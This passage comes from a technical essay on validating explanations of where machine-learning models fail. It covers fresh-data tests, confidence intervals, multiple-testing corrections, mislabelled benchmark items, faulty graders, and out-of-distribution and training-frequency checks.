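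Real searches are often much wider than this, and an analyst widens them further by changing the settings and rerunning the program. Konforti and colleagues point out that the number of slices a method returns strongly affects slice quality, yet people often choose that number by rule of thumb. Someone who tries 5, 10 and 25 slices and keeps the most convincing slice has searched all 40. *meval* (2025), which presents a statistical toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, warns against picking groups to test after seeing the results, which it calls HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known").

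Small groups are the hardest to check because a few errors can change their error rate a lot. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict patients' risk of disease, found its largest gaps when it combined race with type of insurance. The smallest groups in such combinations had only 30 to 45 patients, and the audit had planned no significance test for them, so the paper describes these gaps without claiming them as findings. That seems to me the right policy for any list sorted by gap size, since the top entries may have the least evidence.

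### The fresh-data test

A better check has four steps.

1. Write the description down, precisely enough that two people would agree on which cases fit it.
2. Gather cases that the search did not use, and keep every one that fits, without looking at whether the model got it right.
3. Run the model on these cases and compute the performance gap with its uncertainty.
4. Correct for the number of groups searched or tested.

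For the first step, Johnson and colleagues wrote a rule for the description "a photo of people feeding a giraffe". It required that at least one person be visible, and that either the person be holding food or the giraffe have food in its mouth. A description such as "far away from the camera" needs a similar rule before anyone can test it. The second step matters because many pictures are borderline, and an analyst who can see the model's answers may unintentionally keep the borderline pictures it missed and drop the ones it recognised.

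Fresh cases can come from data that has already been collected. *EvalTree* (2025), a method for finding weaknesses in language models, randomly splits a benchmark into one set for finding them and another for testing them. *SubROC* (2025) splits tabular data the same way, then compares each group it found with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance from the second set. A random split protects against chance and selection effects, but both sets share any faults in how people collected or labelled the data.

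Suppose a vision system recognises 80% of stop signs, measured on 10,000 photographs, which makes the figure accurate to within about one point. A slice discovery method returns 20 missed signs, all in snow. The analyst gathers 40 new photographs of stop signs in snow, and the system recognises 22 of them, or 55%. The performance gap is 25 points.

Forty cases leave considerable uncertainty. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true accuracy:

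[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.55 and n = 40, the interval runs from 40% to 69%, so the gap is plausibly between 11 and 40 points. The table shows how the analyst might judge this result and two others if only a gap of at least 20 points would justify a repair.

| Signs recognised out of 40 | Gap | 95% interval for the gap | Verdict on "at least 20 points worse" |
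|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 points | 35 to 62 | Confirm |
| 22 | 25 points | 11 to 40 | Leave undecided |
| 31 | 2.5 points | −8 to 18 | Refute |

If the system recognises 22 signs, the analyst has good evidence that it does worse in snow, but not that it does 20 points worse. If it recognises 31, the gap could still be 10 points, so the result rules out only a large weakness. Four times as many photographs would make the interval about half as wide.

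Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the simpler interval many people would use, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is too narrow for small samples. In their simulations with 100 cases, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets all of 40 cases wrong, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which each take a few lines of code.

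Bowyer and colleagues also warn that related cases, such as several questions about the same passage, provide less information than separate ones. Forty frames from one drive down a snowy street provide much less information than forty photographs from different streets, and the Wilson interval doesn't account for this.

### How many groups to correct for

If the system's true accuracy in snow were 80%, the probability of 18 or more misses in 40 photographs would be about 0.0003. Whether that is small enough depends on how many descriptions the analyst tested. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% limit by the number of tests. With ten descriptions the limit is 0.005, and the snow result is well below it. With 200 descriptions the limit falls to 0.00025, and the result is slightly above it, so it no longer counts as significant.

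A strong practical reason to keep some data back for testing is that the correction for multiple comparisons then only has to cover the descriptions tested on those data. A program can search thousands of groups on the first set and pass on the ten most promising, so the analyst corrects for ten. Without fresh data, the correction has to cover every group the program searched, and it still doesn't fix a slice that leaves out the model's successes.

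Correcting for multiple tests can also hide real weaknesses. *meval* notes that comparing every pair of groups requires so many tests that a sizeable gap can easily fail to reach significance. It uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, which is somewhat less strict than dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Another option is to control the false discovery rate, for example by accepting that about 5% of the reported groups will be false. *SubROC* does this with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which remains valid however the tests depend on one another. This is useful because slices often overlap.

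*GH-ESD* builds a different check into the search. A vision-language model scores how well each object fits a description, from 0 to 1, and the program tests whether errors become more common as the score rises. This is sensible because a description of a real weakness should predict more errors where it fits better. But the default version sorts the objects by score, measures the slope within many short stretches, and keeps the steepest one. A stretch may contain as few as five objects, so the steepest slope could easily be due to chance. The paper also tries a rank correlation with a significance test, which does account for chance.

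### Johnson and colleagues' user study

Johnson and colleagues tested whether slices help people write correct descriptions. They used an object detection model and photographs from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four made of randomly chosen errors, 60 in all.

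Plumb and colleagues' PlaneSpot groups images using the model's own internal representation, whereas Domino relies on a separate model. PlaneSpot reduces each image's representation to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence in the correct answer as a third, and clusters the resulting points. It then ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, which favours large, error-prone groups. Because confidence is one of the dimensions, images the model missed tend to cluster together, apart from similar images it recognised.

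The 15 participants were computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, one at a time, without knowing which method had produced them. Each slice was shown as a page of 20 images with the errors marked. For each slice, participants described a group on which they thought the model underperformed, selected the images that fitted the description and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three participants saw each slice, and the study collected 180 hypotheses in total.

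To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by similarity to the description, then looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They didn't know which method had produced the hypothesis or how the model had performed on the images. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the hypotheses and excluded the other 44 from the correctness analysis. A hypothesis counted as correct if the performance gap was at least 20 points.

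| Source of the slices | Correct hypotheses | Images fitting the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 70 of the 136 hypotheses (51%) were correct. Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not, and neither was the difference between Domino and PlaneSpot. PlaneSpot may still help, since the published standard errors suggest that its true advantage over random errors could plausibly be anywhere from minus 6 to plus 34 percentage points. The 35% for random errors is a useful baseline for the other figures, because a person who looks at a random set of mistakes and names something difficult will be right fairly often.

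The last column shows that a coherent slice does not guarantee a correct hypothesis. Participants found slices from PlaneSpot and Domino equally coherent and rated both as easier to describe than random errors, but Domino's slices led to correct hypotheses much more often. Across the two methods' slices, the correlation between the number of images that fitted the description and the correctness of the hypothesis was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from the two methods.

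People also disagreed about what the slices had in common. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the slices from PlaneSpot and Domino. For 30%, all three descriptions differed. An analyst should therefore test the description rather than the slice. If colleagues propose three descriptions, each needs its own test and counts towards the correction for multiple testing.

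The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers gathered the matching images. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views highest, and the model detected broccoli in 88% of the images CLIP ranked as most typical but in only 58% of all broccoli images. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared each group with another sample chosen by CLIP, and 51% of the hypotheses were correct. The share fell to 37% when they compared each group with all images of the object instead. It rose to 68% when they changed the ranking to favour whatever distinguished the description from a plain picture of the object. Domino came first and random errors last each time, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than any single percentage. But all three approaches used CLIP, and this may have favoured Domino, which also uses CLIP to form its slices.

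Two other features of the study probably make the results look firmer than they are. The matching images came from the same test data that the methods had searched, so they could include some of the failures that had suggested the description. The significance test also treated the 136 hypotheses as independent, although as many as three concerned the same slice.

The participants were students, and the study used one model and one dataset of everyday objects. Radiologists describing X-rays might write better descriptions, or might disagree in other ways. The study also tested only where the model fails, not why. If the model does fail more often on "broccoli on pizza", the reason could be that the pieces are small, that cheese covers them, or that the annotators labelled toppings carelessly.

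In a later user study, four practitioners compared *HiBug2* with an earlier version on coherence, coverage, insight and ease of use. All four preferred *HiBug2* on every criterion, but none of the criteria measures whether a description is true. Another later study, *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, found that people who had learned a language model's failure patterns became better at predicting when it would err. Knowing true patterns is therefore useful, but the study doesn't show how often people can recognise a false one.

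That paper also illustrates the difference between failing often and failing more often than elsewhere. It considers a pattern worth teaching if the model's error rate on it is at least one third. The older model GPT-3.5-turbo met that threshold in every mathematics subject in a widely used benchmark. This result is useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the model for mathematics, but identifying a subject as a particular weakness requires the performance gap.

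### Measuring how many findings are false

Counting false discoveries is difficult because nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses. A slice that matches no known weakness might be a false discovery or a new weakness. To get around this, Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, which generates simple pictures of coloured shapes and trains models to fail on chosen combinations. Since the researchers control everything that varies in the pictures, they know all the weaknesses. Across 100 such models, PlaneSpot found 88% of the weaknesses with a false discovery rate of 2%, and Domino found 64% with a rate of 7%.

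These rates look far better than the results of the user study, in which half of the hypotheses from PlaneSpot's slices were wrong. The design of SpotCheck probably explains much of the difference. Its models get almost everything wrong inside a weak group and about 99% right outside it. A cluster of errors therefore almost certainly comes from a real weakness, and the zebra problem can't arise because there are almost no successes inside the group for a method to leave out. On real photographs with planted weaknesses, PlaneSpot found only 48% of the weaknesses and Domino 38%, even under a more lenient definition of a match, and Plumb and colleagues could not calculate a false discovery rate.

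*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a complete list by retesting each finding. In its experiments, a language model investigates another model by sending it queries and reporting patterns in its behaviour. It might look for dishes whose recipes come out longer in French than in English, or for the kinds of pattern that an image generator can mirror correctly. Most of these behaviours aren't errors, but the statistical problem is the same. The researchers took five existing methods, none of which included a statistical test, and retested each reported pattern with 100 fresh queries. They estimated that the false discovery rate, the share of reported patterns that are false, was between 0.4 and 1.

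Madras and colleagues distinguish a failure case, which is a single striking example, from a failure mode, which is a pattern that predicts further failures. An investigator that finds a few cases can easily report a mode that doesn't exist.

They then added a test to each method. Half of the queries went to finding patterns and half to testing them, and a procedure called eBH decided which to keep. It gives each pattern an e-value, which is roughly the money a gambler would have after starting with one dollar and betting against the claim that there is no such pattern. If there are K patterns and the target false discovery rate is α, eBH keeps the k patterns with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which

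k-th largest e-value ≥ K / (α × k)

With 20 patterns and a target of 10%, a pattern needs an e-value of 200 to pass if it is the only strong one, but only 40 if five are strong. The procedure brought the false discovery rate close to its 10% target, but it also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. Some of that loss occurred because queries used for tests were not available for the search. A new method in the same paper, DISCO, corrects for the number of patterns it tested instead of a maximum fixed in advance, and it found more true patterns than the other methods that controlled the false discovery rate. Even a pattern that passes may hold only for the way the investigator wrote its queries.

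### Testing a group is not testing its description

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used fresh data to test a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They ran a simplified Domino on about 22,000 images to define 15 groups, then assigned another 22,000 images to those groups and measured the model's accuracy in each. After a Bonferroni correction, 11 of the 15 groups differed significantly from the rest, with accuracies ranging from 61% to 92%. The grouping didn't use the true diagnoses, so it could not have just put the images the model got wrong together.

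Groups can also differ in accuracy because they contain different proportions of sick patients. The model detects 47% of enlarged hearts and correctly clears 94% of normal ones. If those two rates were the same in every group, accuracy would still range from 90% in the group with the lowest proportion of enlarged hearts (8%) to 65% in the group with the highest (61%). The mix of patients alone could therefore produce most of the range in accuracy across the 15 groups, so Bissoto and colleagues also compared the two rates separately. The detection rate differed significantly in 7 groups and the clearance rate in 10.

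Even these comparisons need care, because the grouping used the model's own predictions. The group with 61% accuracy consists almost entirely of images that the model had marked as showing an enlarged heart. Within it, the model detects 98% of enlarged hearts but correctly identifies only 2% of normal ones, as one would expect in a group made up of its positive answers. A hospital could still send these images to a specialist, as the paper suggests, since the model is often wrong about them. But the group doesn't correspond to any recognisable kind of patient.

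The algorithm also assigned the fresh images to the groups, so the test confirmed the groups but not their descriptions. Bissoto and colleagues wrote the descriptions afterwards from patient and image records. For two of the groups, the only feature they could name was that the X-rays showed the chest from the side. The model's accuracy was 83% on one of these groups and 85% on the other, compared with 87% overall. The same paper reports 87% accuracy on all 3,287 side views in the test data, so it would be wrong to conclude from these descriptions that the model struggles with side views.

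## Checking for wrong labels, faulty graders and flawed tasks

A group of cases can have a high error rate on every new batch of data even if the model handles those cases well. For example, the people who wrote the reference answers for a set of photographs might have counted only the ducks in full view, while the model also counts the half-hidden ones. The model's counts will disagree with the reference answers on both old and new photographs if the same rule is used for both. The gap is repeatable, but it comes from how the reference answers were written, so training the model to count better won't close it.

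Problems other than different counting rules can also cause this. A reference answer may be plainly wrong or missing. The grader (the program or person that compares outputs with reference answers) may reject a valid answer because of its form. A task may leave out something needed to solve it, so that no answer is correct. Slice discovery methods take the grader's decisions as given, so they can't tell these faults from the model's mistakes.

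### What the name tagger's patterns point to

Hedderich and colleagues tested a tagger, a program that finds names in text, and it did much worse on OntoNotes than on its home dataset. For each pattern PREMISE found in the errors, an analyst can ask whether a careful reader would accept the tagger's output.

| Pattern | What lies behind it | Does it point to a weakness in the tagger? |
|---|---|---|
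| "God", "Jesus", "Samuel" | Bible passages that nobody labelled | Impossible to tell until someone labels them |
| "Wall" with "Street", and "'s" | OntoNotes has different labelling rules for such names | No, if the output is right under the rules the tagger learned |
| Codes for left and right brackets | Different preprocessing of the text | Only to unfamiliarity with the codes, which a conversion step could remove |

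An invented example shows how much such faults can cost. Precision is the share of the tagger's finds that are right, recall is the share of names in the key that it finds, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a text contains 100 names and the tagger finds all of them. If 20 of the names are in unlabelled passages, the answer key has only 80, and the other 20 finds count as false alarms. Precision is 80%, recall is 100%, and F1 is 0.89. If instead the key covers all 100 names but includes a following "'s" in 20 of them, and the tagger does not, exact matching counts each disagreement as both a false alarm and a miss. F1 is then 0.80, even though the tagger found every name.

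None of the patterns in the table shows that the tagger is bad at recognising names, although others among the 190 may. The tagger may have real trouble with the Bible, since OntoNotes covers a wider range of topics than its home dataset. We can't tell from the unlabelled passages, because the grader counts even correctly recognised names there as errors.

The retraining experiment leaves the same question open. Hedderich and colleagues repeated it 20 times with different random selections. Retraining on sentences chosen by pattern gave an F1 score 0.05 higher than retraining on random ones, far more than the standard errors of 0.003 and 0.005, so chance does not explain the difference. But the retraining sentences came from OntoNotes' own training data and were labelled under its rules. A tagger that learns to mark "Wall Street" as OntoNotes does will score higher without getting better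 at detecting names. To separate the two effects, someone could relabel a few hundred test sentences under the tagger's original rules, then score the tagger on them before and after retraining.

### How programs find suspect labels

Rereading every label in a large dataset is too expensive, so programs look for labels that models reject. One simple score is the average probability that several models give to the recorded label:

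score(x) = (1/M) × Σ P(recorded label | x) under model m, summing over the M models

The cases with the lowest scores may be mislabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested this idea on 50,000 ImageNet photographs that people had relabelled twice. According to the relabelling it uses as its main standard, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among the photographs that one common classifier misclassified, and 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers in a larger set misclassified. Among the 1,892 photographs with the lowest average scores, it was 58%. An analyst who collects cases that many models fail on will therefore collect label errors too.

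Guo links these figures with a short equation:

θ = π × c / f

Here θ is the share of wrong labels among the selected photographs, π is the share in the whole set, f is the share of photographs selected, and c is the share of all wrongly labelled photographs that were selected. With θ = 61%, π = 11.1% and f = 3.8%, c is about 21%. Wrong labels are much more common in the selection than in the whole set, but the selection still misses nearly four-fifths of them. For each wrongly labelled photograph it misses, at least one classifier gave the wrong label as its answer and got credit for it.

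A rejected label may still be correct. Of the photographs whose label none of the 66 classifiers predicted, 39% were labelled correctly. The classifiers had all learned from ImageNet's labels, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 66 independent judges. Many of the correctly labelled photographs showed several labelled objects, and a classifier may have named a different one. Only 11% of all the photographs that the classifiers missed were the hard cases a developer would want to find, with a correct label and one kind of object that no classifier named.

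As a model improves, mistakes in the test account for a larger share of its apparent errors. Suppose 10 of 100 questions have a wrong answer key that the model never matches. A model that misses 40 of the other 90 has 50 apparent errors, a fifth of them caused by the key. A better model that misses only 10 of the other 90 has 20 apparent errors, half of them caused by the key. Guo found something similar in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in which only 0.8% of labels are wrong. In one of the strictest tests, the most accurate classifiers failed on only 13 pictures, 7 of which had wrong labels.

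Another approach uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of right and wrong answers. A question that able test-takers miss more often than weak ones is probably flawed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) applies this method to flag suspect items in tests for language models. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. The other 19% of flagged items were sound.

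Land also found a model whose answers matched the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. This is consistent with the model having seen the test during training. As with the questions about clocks, a search through the model's errors would miss most of the mislabeled items.

A program can also ask a language model to propose a different answer and explain why. This gives a reviewer something specific to check, such as a line of algebra or a missing assumption, which a low probability does not. However, a wrong proposal can come with fluent reasons, and the models that write them miss many label errors. Guo asked two recent vision-language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On photographs that classifiers had failed, 86% of the labels both models rejected were actually wrong, and the models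 caught 68% of the wrong labels. On randomly chosen photographs, those figures fell to 68% and 47%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong, the models caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator found.

### How many apparent errors were the model's own

Several teams have reread cases that a grader marked wrong and tried to work out what was at fault. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe which kinds of text activate particular features inside another model. An automatic labelling process produced the reference descriptions, and a language model judge scored how closely each new description matched its reference. The researchers then analysed 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero.

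| Reason for the zero | Share |
|---|---|
| The reference description was ambiguous, noisy or wrong | 43.5% |
| The judge rejected a description that matched | 11% |
| The feature was active too rarely to describe well | 18% |
| The model gave a bad description for no such reason | 27% |

Li and colleagues stress the last figure, but they also class the rarely active features as model errors. By that count, model errors accounted for 45% of the zeros and flaws in the test for about 55%. In one case, a feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". The model correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, but the reference description was about technical terms in computing.

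In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recommend repairs from the complaints in vehicle warranty claims. A language-model judge scored 81 of 1,500 recommendations below 0.8, and the researchers inspected these by hand. They report that "a substantial fraction" were not real failures, because the recommendation differed from the recorded repair only in wording or level of detail. The remaining errors had no dominant type, so an explanation that named one cause for all 81 would have been wrong.

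Mo and colleagues' other results suggest that the judge also made mistakes in the model's favour. It scored only 5.4% of the recommendations below 0.8, whereas people who scored 200 cases on the same scale put 18.5% below that mark. If the two samples are comparable, the judge accepted many recommendations that people would have rejected, and inspecting the 81 low scores could not reveal them. On a subset of claims with clear, human-checked references, accuracy rose from 81.5% to 92.0%. Faulty references probably explain some of this increase, but clear claims may also be easier.

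The largest share of failures attributed to the test comes from physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine six benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. For four of them, the physicists reviewed every question where the grader had rejected all of the language model GPT-5.6-Sol's answers in a preliminary run.

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Faulty question or reference | Grader error | Model error |
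|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

By this count, 95% of the apparent errors were not model errors. Some questions had no answer. One asked how long an electron took to reach a detector but gave neither a distance nor a speed, and the model replied that nobody could determine the time. For another question, whoever wrote the reference answer made an arithmetic mistake and got −√2. The model's answer of 2 − √2 was correct.

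The count of 12 model errors is probably too low, for two reasons. A question with a faulty reference counted as a benchmark error even if the model had also answered it badly. The reviewers could also see the model's response and a preliminary AI-written review, either of which may have swayed them. The audit covered only questions that a very strong model kept failing, so the shares would be quite different for a weaker model or easier questions.

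Programming benchmarks have similar problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks taken from real bug fixes, and a model's fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests call a function by a name that isn't in the task description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check fixes for three bugs, but the description mentions only one.

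OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken. In one review, AI agents could run the tests and inspect the code, and a researcher made the final decision. That review judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, while engineers judged 34.1% to be. These are shares of tasks, so they don't show what proportion of any model's failures were undeserved. The engineers were also more likely than the agents to find tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, which would hide a model's error rather than record a false one.

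Not every collection of hard cases is full of bad labels. For ImageNet-A, human annotators selected clear pictures of single objects from photographs that a classifier got wrong. In a sample that Guo's annotator relabelled, 10% of the labels were wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole.

### Testing the grader on its own

PHYBench and PRISM-Physics both compare answers using fixed rules, which can mark a correct answer wrong. In one PHYBench question about the tension in a rope, the grader gave no credit for the model's answer, P/(3√6), even though it equals the reference answer, √6P/18. A slice discovery method could easily describe the resulting errors as "problems whose answers contain square roots", and that description might also fit errors on new problems.

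The simplest check is to grade the model's stored outputs again by another method. Since the outputs stay the same, any change in accuracy must come from the grading. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, does this for some of its comparisons. It also checks the stages before grading, including the reference answers, the wording of the prompt and the step that extracts an answer from the model's text. The audit examined 120 combinations of a benchmark and a possible fault, and found the fault in 34.

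Adding a second grader helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines tasks where a model must apply written rules. It identifies errors shared by the program that generated the reference answers and the rerun that checked them, so in those cases agreement between the two runs was not evidence that the answers were correct.

An audit can also fail. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a test of whether scores depended on the format of multiple-choice options. On two benchmarks, the program that built the prompts ignored the format change every time, so the model received the same text as before. Anyone who saw the unchanged scores would have concluded that the format didn't matter. Before trusting a result like this, an analyst should read a few of the prompts the model received.

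### Relabelling without seeing the model's answer

When the labels themselves are in doubt, people have to answer the questions again. A sound procedure has five steps.

1. Draw cases that the grader marked wrong and cases that it marked right, both from the slice and from the rest of the data, and shuffle them. Add some cases whose correct answer is already certain.
2. Give each case to two reviewers who know the subject. Show them the input and the labelling rules, but hide the model's output, the grader's decision and, if possible, the recorded reference answer.
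3. Ask each reviewer to write down every acceptable answer, or to note that the question has none. A third reviewer settles disagreements.
4. Compare the model's stored outputs with the reviewers' answers, and accept equivalent forms.
5. Recompute the accuracy on the slice, the accuracy on all the data and the performance gap.

Hiding the model's output keeps reviewers who would have found the right answer from being misled by a fluent wrong one. OpenAI's engineers judged each SWE-Bench Pro task from its description, tests and reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. Reviewers for the two physics benchmarks not in the table were instructed to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution.

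Two reviewers are necessary because even experts disagree. In the physics audit, two people reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and disagreed on 56 of them, or 29%. In 34 of those cases, they disagreed only about whether the question or the grader was at fault, but in the other 22 they disagreed about whether the model had made an error, which matters more. Reviewers also miss wrong labels. On cases with known answers, Guo's single annotator never rejected a correct label but missed 4 of the 14 wrong ones.

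Reviewers need to see cases that the model got right because a wrong key can also give a model credit it doesn't deserve. Let a be the original accuracy, u the share of answers marked right that reviewers find wrong, and v the share of answers marked wrong that they find right. Then

corrected accuracy = a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × v

Guo's results for ImageNet-Hard, another set of photographs that a model had failed on, show why u matters. When Guo accepted both the original labels and the classes that human relabellers had found, the best model's accuracy rose by 8.0 points. When Guo accepted only the relabellers' classes, 26% of the model's original errors became correct and 13% of its original successes became errors, so its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The formula gives the same result, since 0.643 × 0.87 + 0.357 × 0.26 is about 0.65. The list of errors, which error explanations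 are based on, can therefore change a great deal while the total score hardly moves.

Reviewers need to check the rest of the data in the same way as the slice. Suppose a model answers 80% of 10,000 questions correctly, but only 50 of the 100 counting questions among them. Reviewers find that the model was right on 25 of the 50 counting questions marked wrong, and wrong on 10 of the 50 marked right, so its accuracy on the slice rises to 65%. The slice is too small for these corrections to change overall accuracy much, but relabelling a sample of the other questions raises estimated overall accuracy to 83%.

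| What the analyst relabels | Accuracy on the slice | Accuracy on all the data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Only the slice's errors | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| The slice's errors and correct answers | 65% | 80% | 15 points |
| Both, in the slice and elsewhere | 65% | 83% | 18 points |

Questions without a defensible answer should be excluded from the calculation, whether or not the model got credit for them. In the preliminary run on HLE-Physics, the grader accepted the model's answers to 104 of 202 questions, or 51%. The 86 questions found to be faulty were all among the rejected ones, so removing them would raise the score to 104 of 116, or 90%, without any change in the model. Ansari and colleagues reran the model on the remaining questions and report 79%, averaged over four attempts. They note that the model had often solved the removed questions correctly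 even though the reference answer was wrong. Nobody checked the 104 accepted questions for faults, so some of that credit may be undeserved.

In the counting example, the 95% interval for accuracy on the slice runs from 55% to 74%, which puts the gap between about 9 and 28 points. The model seems to be worse at counting, though perhaps not by 20 points. But half of the errors that led to the explanation were not the model's, so the analyst should rerun the search on the corrected list before asking what causes the rest.

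## Checking for unfamiliar inputs, missing training data and hidden third factors

If a performance gap remains after testing on fresh data and correcting the labels, the model really is worse on the slice, but the reason is still unknown. For the vision system that misses stop signs in snow, at least four situations would produce the same slice with the same description.

| Situation | What it would mean for stop signs in snow | Check |
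|---|---|---|
| The inputs are unlike the training data | No training photograph shows a sign in snow | Distance from the nearest training examples |
| The inputs are familiar but rare | Fifty of a million training photographs show one | Counts in the training data |
| The inputs are hard | Snow covers half of the sign | Error rates of other models and of people |
| Another property does the damage | Most snowy photographs are dim, and the model fails in dim light | Comparison within groups of equal brightness |

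Several of these causes can be present at once. More photographs of snowy signs would probably help if the training data had few or none. They would do little if the snow hides the sign. If the problem is dim light, they would help only because many of them happened to be dim.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Many programs try to detect out-of-distribution inputs, and most of them reuse a trained classifier. One common detector takes the network's internal representation z of an input and measures how far it lies from the average representation μ of each class c:

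distance = smallest value, over the classes, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Σ describes how training inputs spread around their class averages, so distance counts for less in directions where those inputs vary a lot. Another detector uses only the highest probability the model gives to any class, and treats a low value as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither method measures whether an input comes from outside the training data. Training does not push a classifier to learn features beyond those that separate its own classes. When they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, its representations of the dogs overlapped heavily with those of the cats. The distance detector scored 0.537 at picking out the dogs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.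 Probabilities can also mislead, because a familiar but ambiguous picture leaves the model uncertain, while a model trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them.

An analyst who already has a slice has an easier task than a detector, because the analyst needs to check for only one kind of strange input rather than every kind. For each photograph in the slice, the analyst can use a separate model's embedding to retrieve the closest training photographs and look at them. If many of them show snowy stop signs, the slice is familiar, even if a detector scores it as unfamiliar.

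Even if the training data include no similar examples, unfamiliarity may not be why a model fails, because models often succeed on unusual inputs and fail on usual ones. *TrustLoRA* (2025) therefore separates detecting unfamiliar inputs from detecting failures. A failure detector should accept a correct answer about a known class even if the picture looks different from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes errors that come from a model's structure or training rather than from gaps in the data. In its example, developers choose the training settings that give the best overall score, and the resulting model fails to learn one particular traffic sign.

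The analyst therefore has to show that unfamiliarity goes together with error. Suppose the system misses 180 of 400 new photographs of stop signs in snow, or 45%, and 300 of the 400 lie far from anything in the training data. The misses could be distributed in either of these ways:

| | Misses among 300 unfamiliar photographs | Misses among 100 familiar photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity may matter | 165 (55%) | 15 (15%) |
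| No sign that it matters | 135 (45%) | 45 (45%) |

In both cases, 75% of the slice would be out-of-distribution. The comparison needs a measure of familiarity that does not use the model's own confidence, since unconfident answers tend to be wrong more often for many reasons. Even the difference between 55% and 15% is only an association, because the unfamiliar photographs may also have the deepest snow.

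Researchers disagree about what to do if unfamiliar inputs turn out to matter. According to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), some hold that a model should cope with every change in appearance that leaves the right answer the same, and that detectors should look only for new classes. The paper argues instead that some changed inputs lie outside a model's proper scope, and that the system should flag them and discard the prediction.

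### Familiar but rare

If the training data are public, anyone can count how often something occurs in them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for the language model OLMo-7B in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents that contain both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris". The logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalls the fact.

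The correlation is much less useful for individual facts, even though its strength suggests that rarity explains most failures. For Catalan, the best rule based on counts alone predicted that the model would recall any fact found in at least 2,506 documents, and it was right only 63% of the time. The model correctly recalled 384 facts below that threshold, about a third of the total. Liu and colleagues attribute most such successes to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. So a low count in one language doesn't show that the model had too little to learn from.

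The same number of occurrences can also be enough in one training set and too few in another. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compared language models trained on 10 million words with models trained on 100 million. On average, models learned a word less well from the smaller set when the word occurred equally often in both, probably because models learn more from the larger set about the contexts in which rare words appear.

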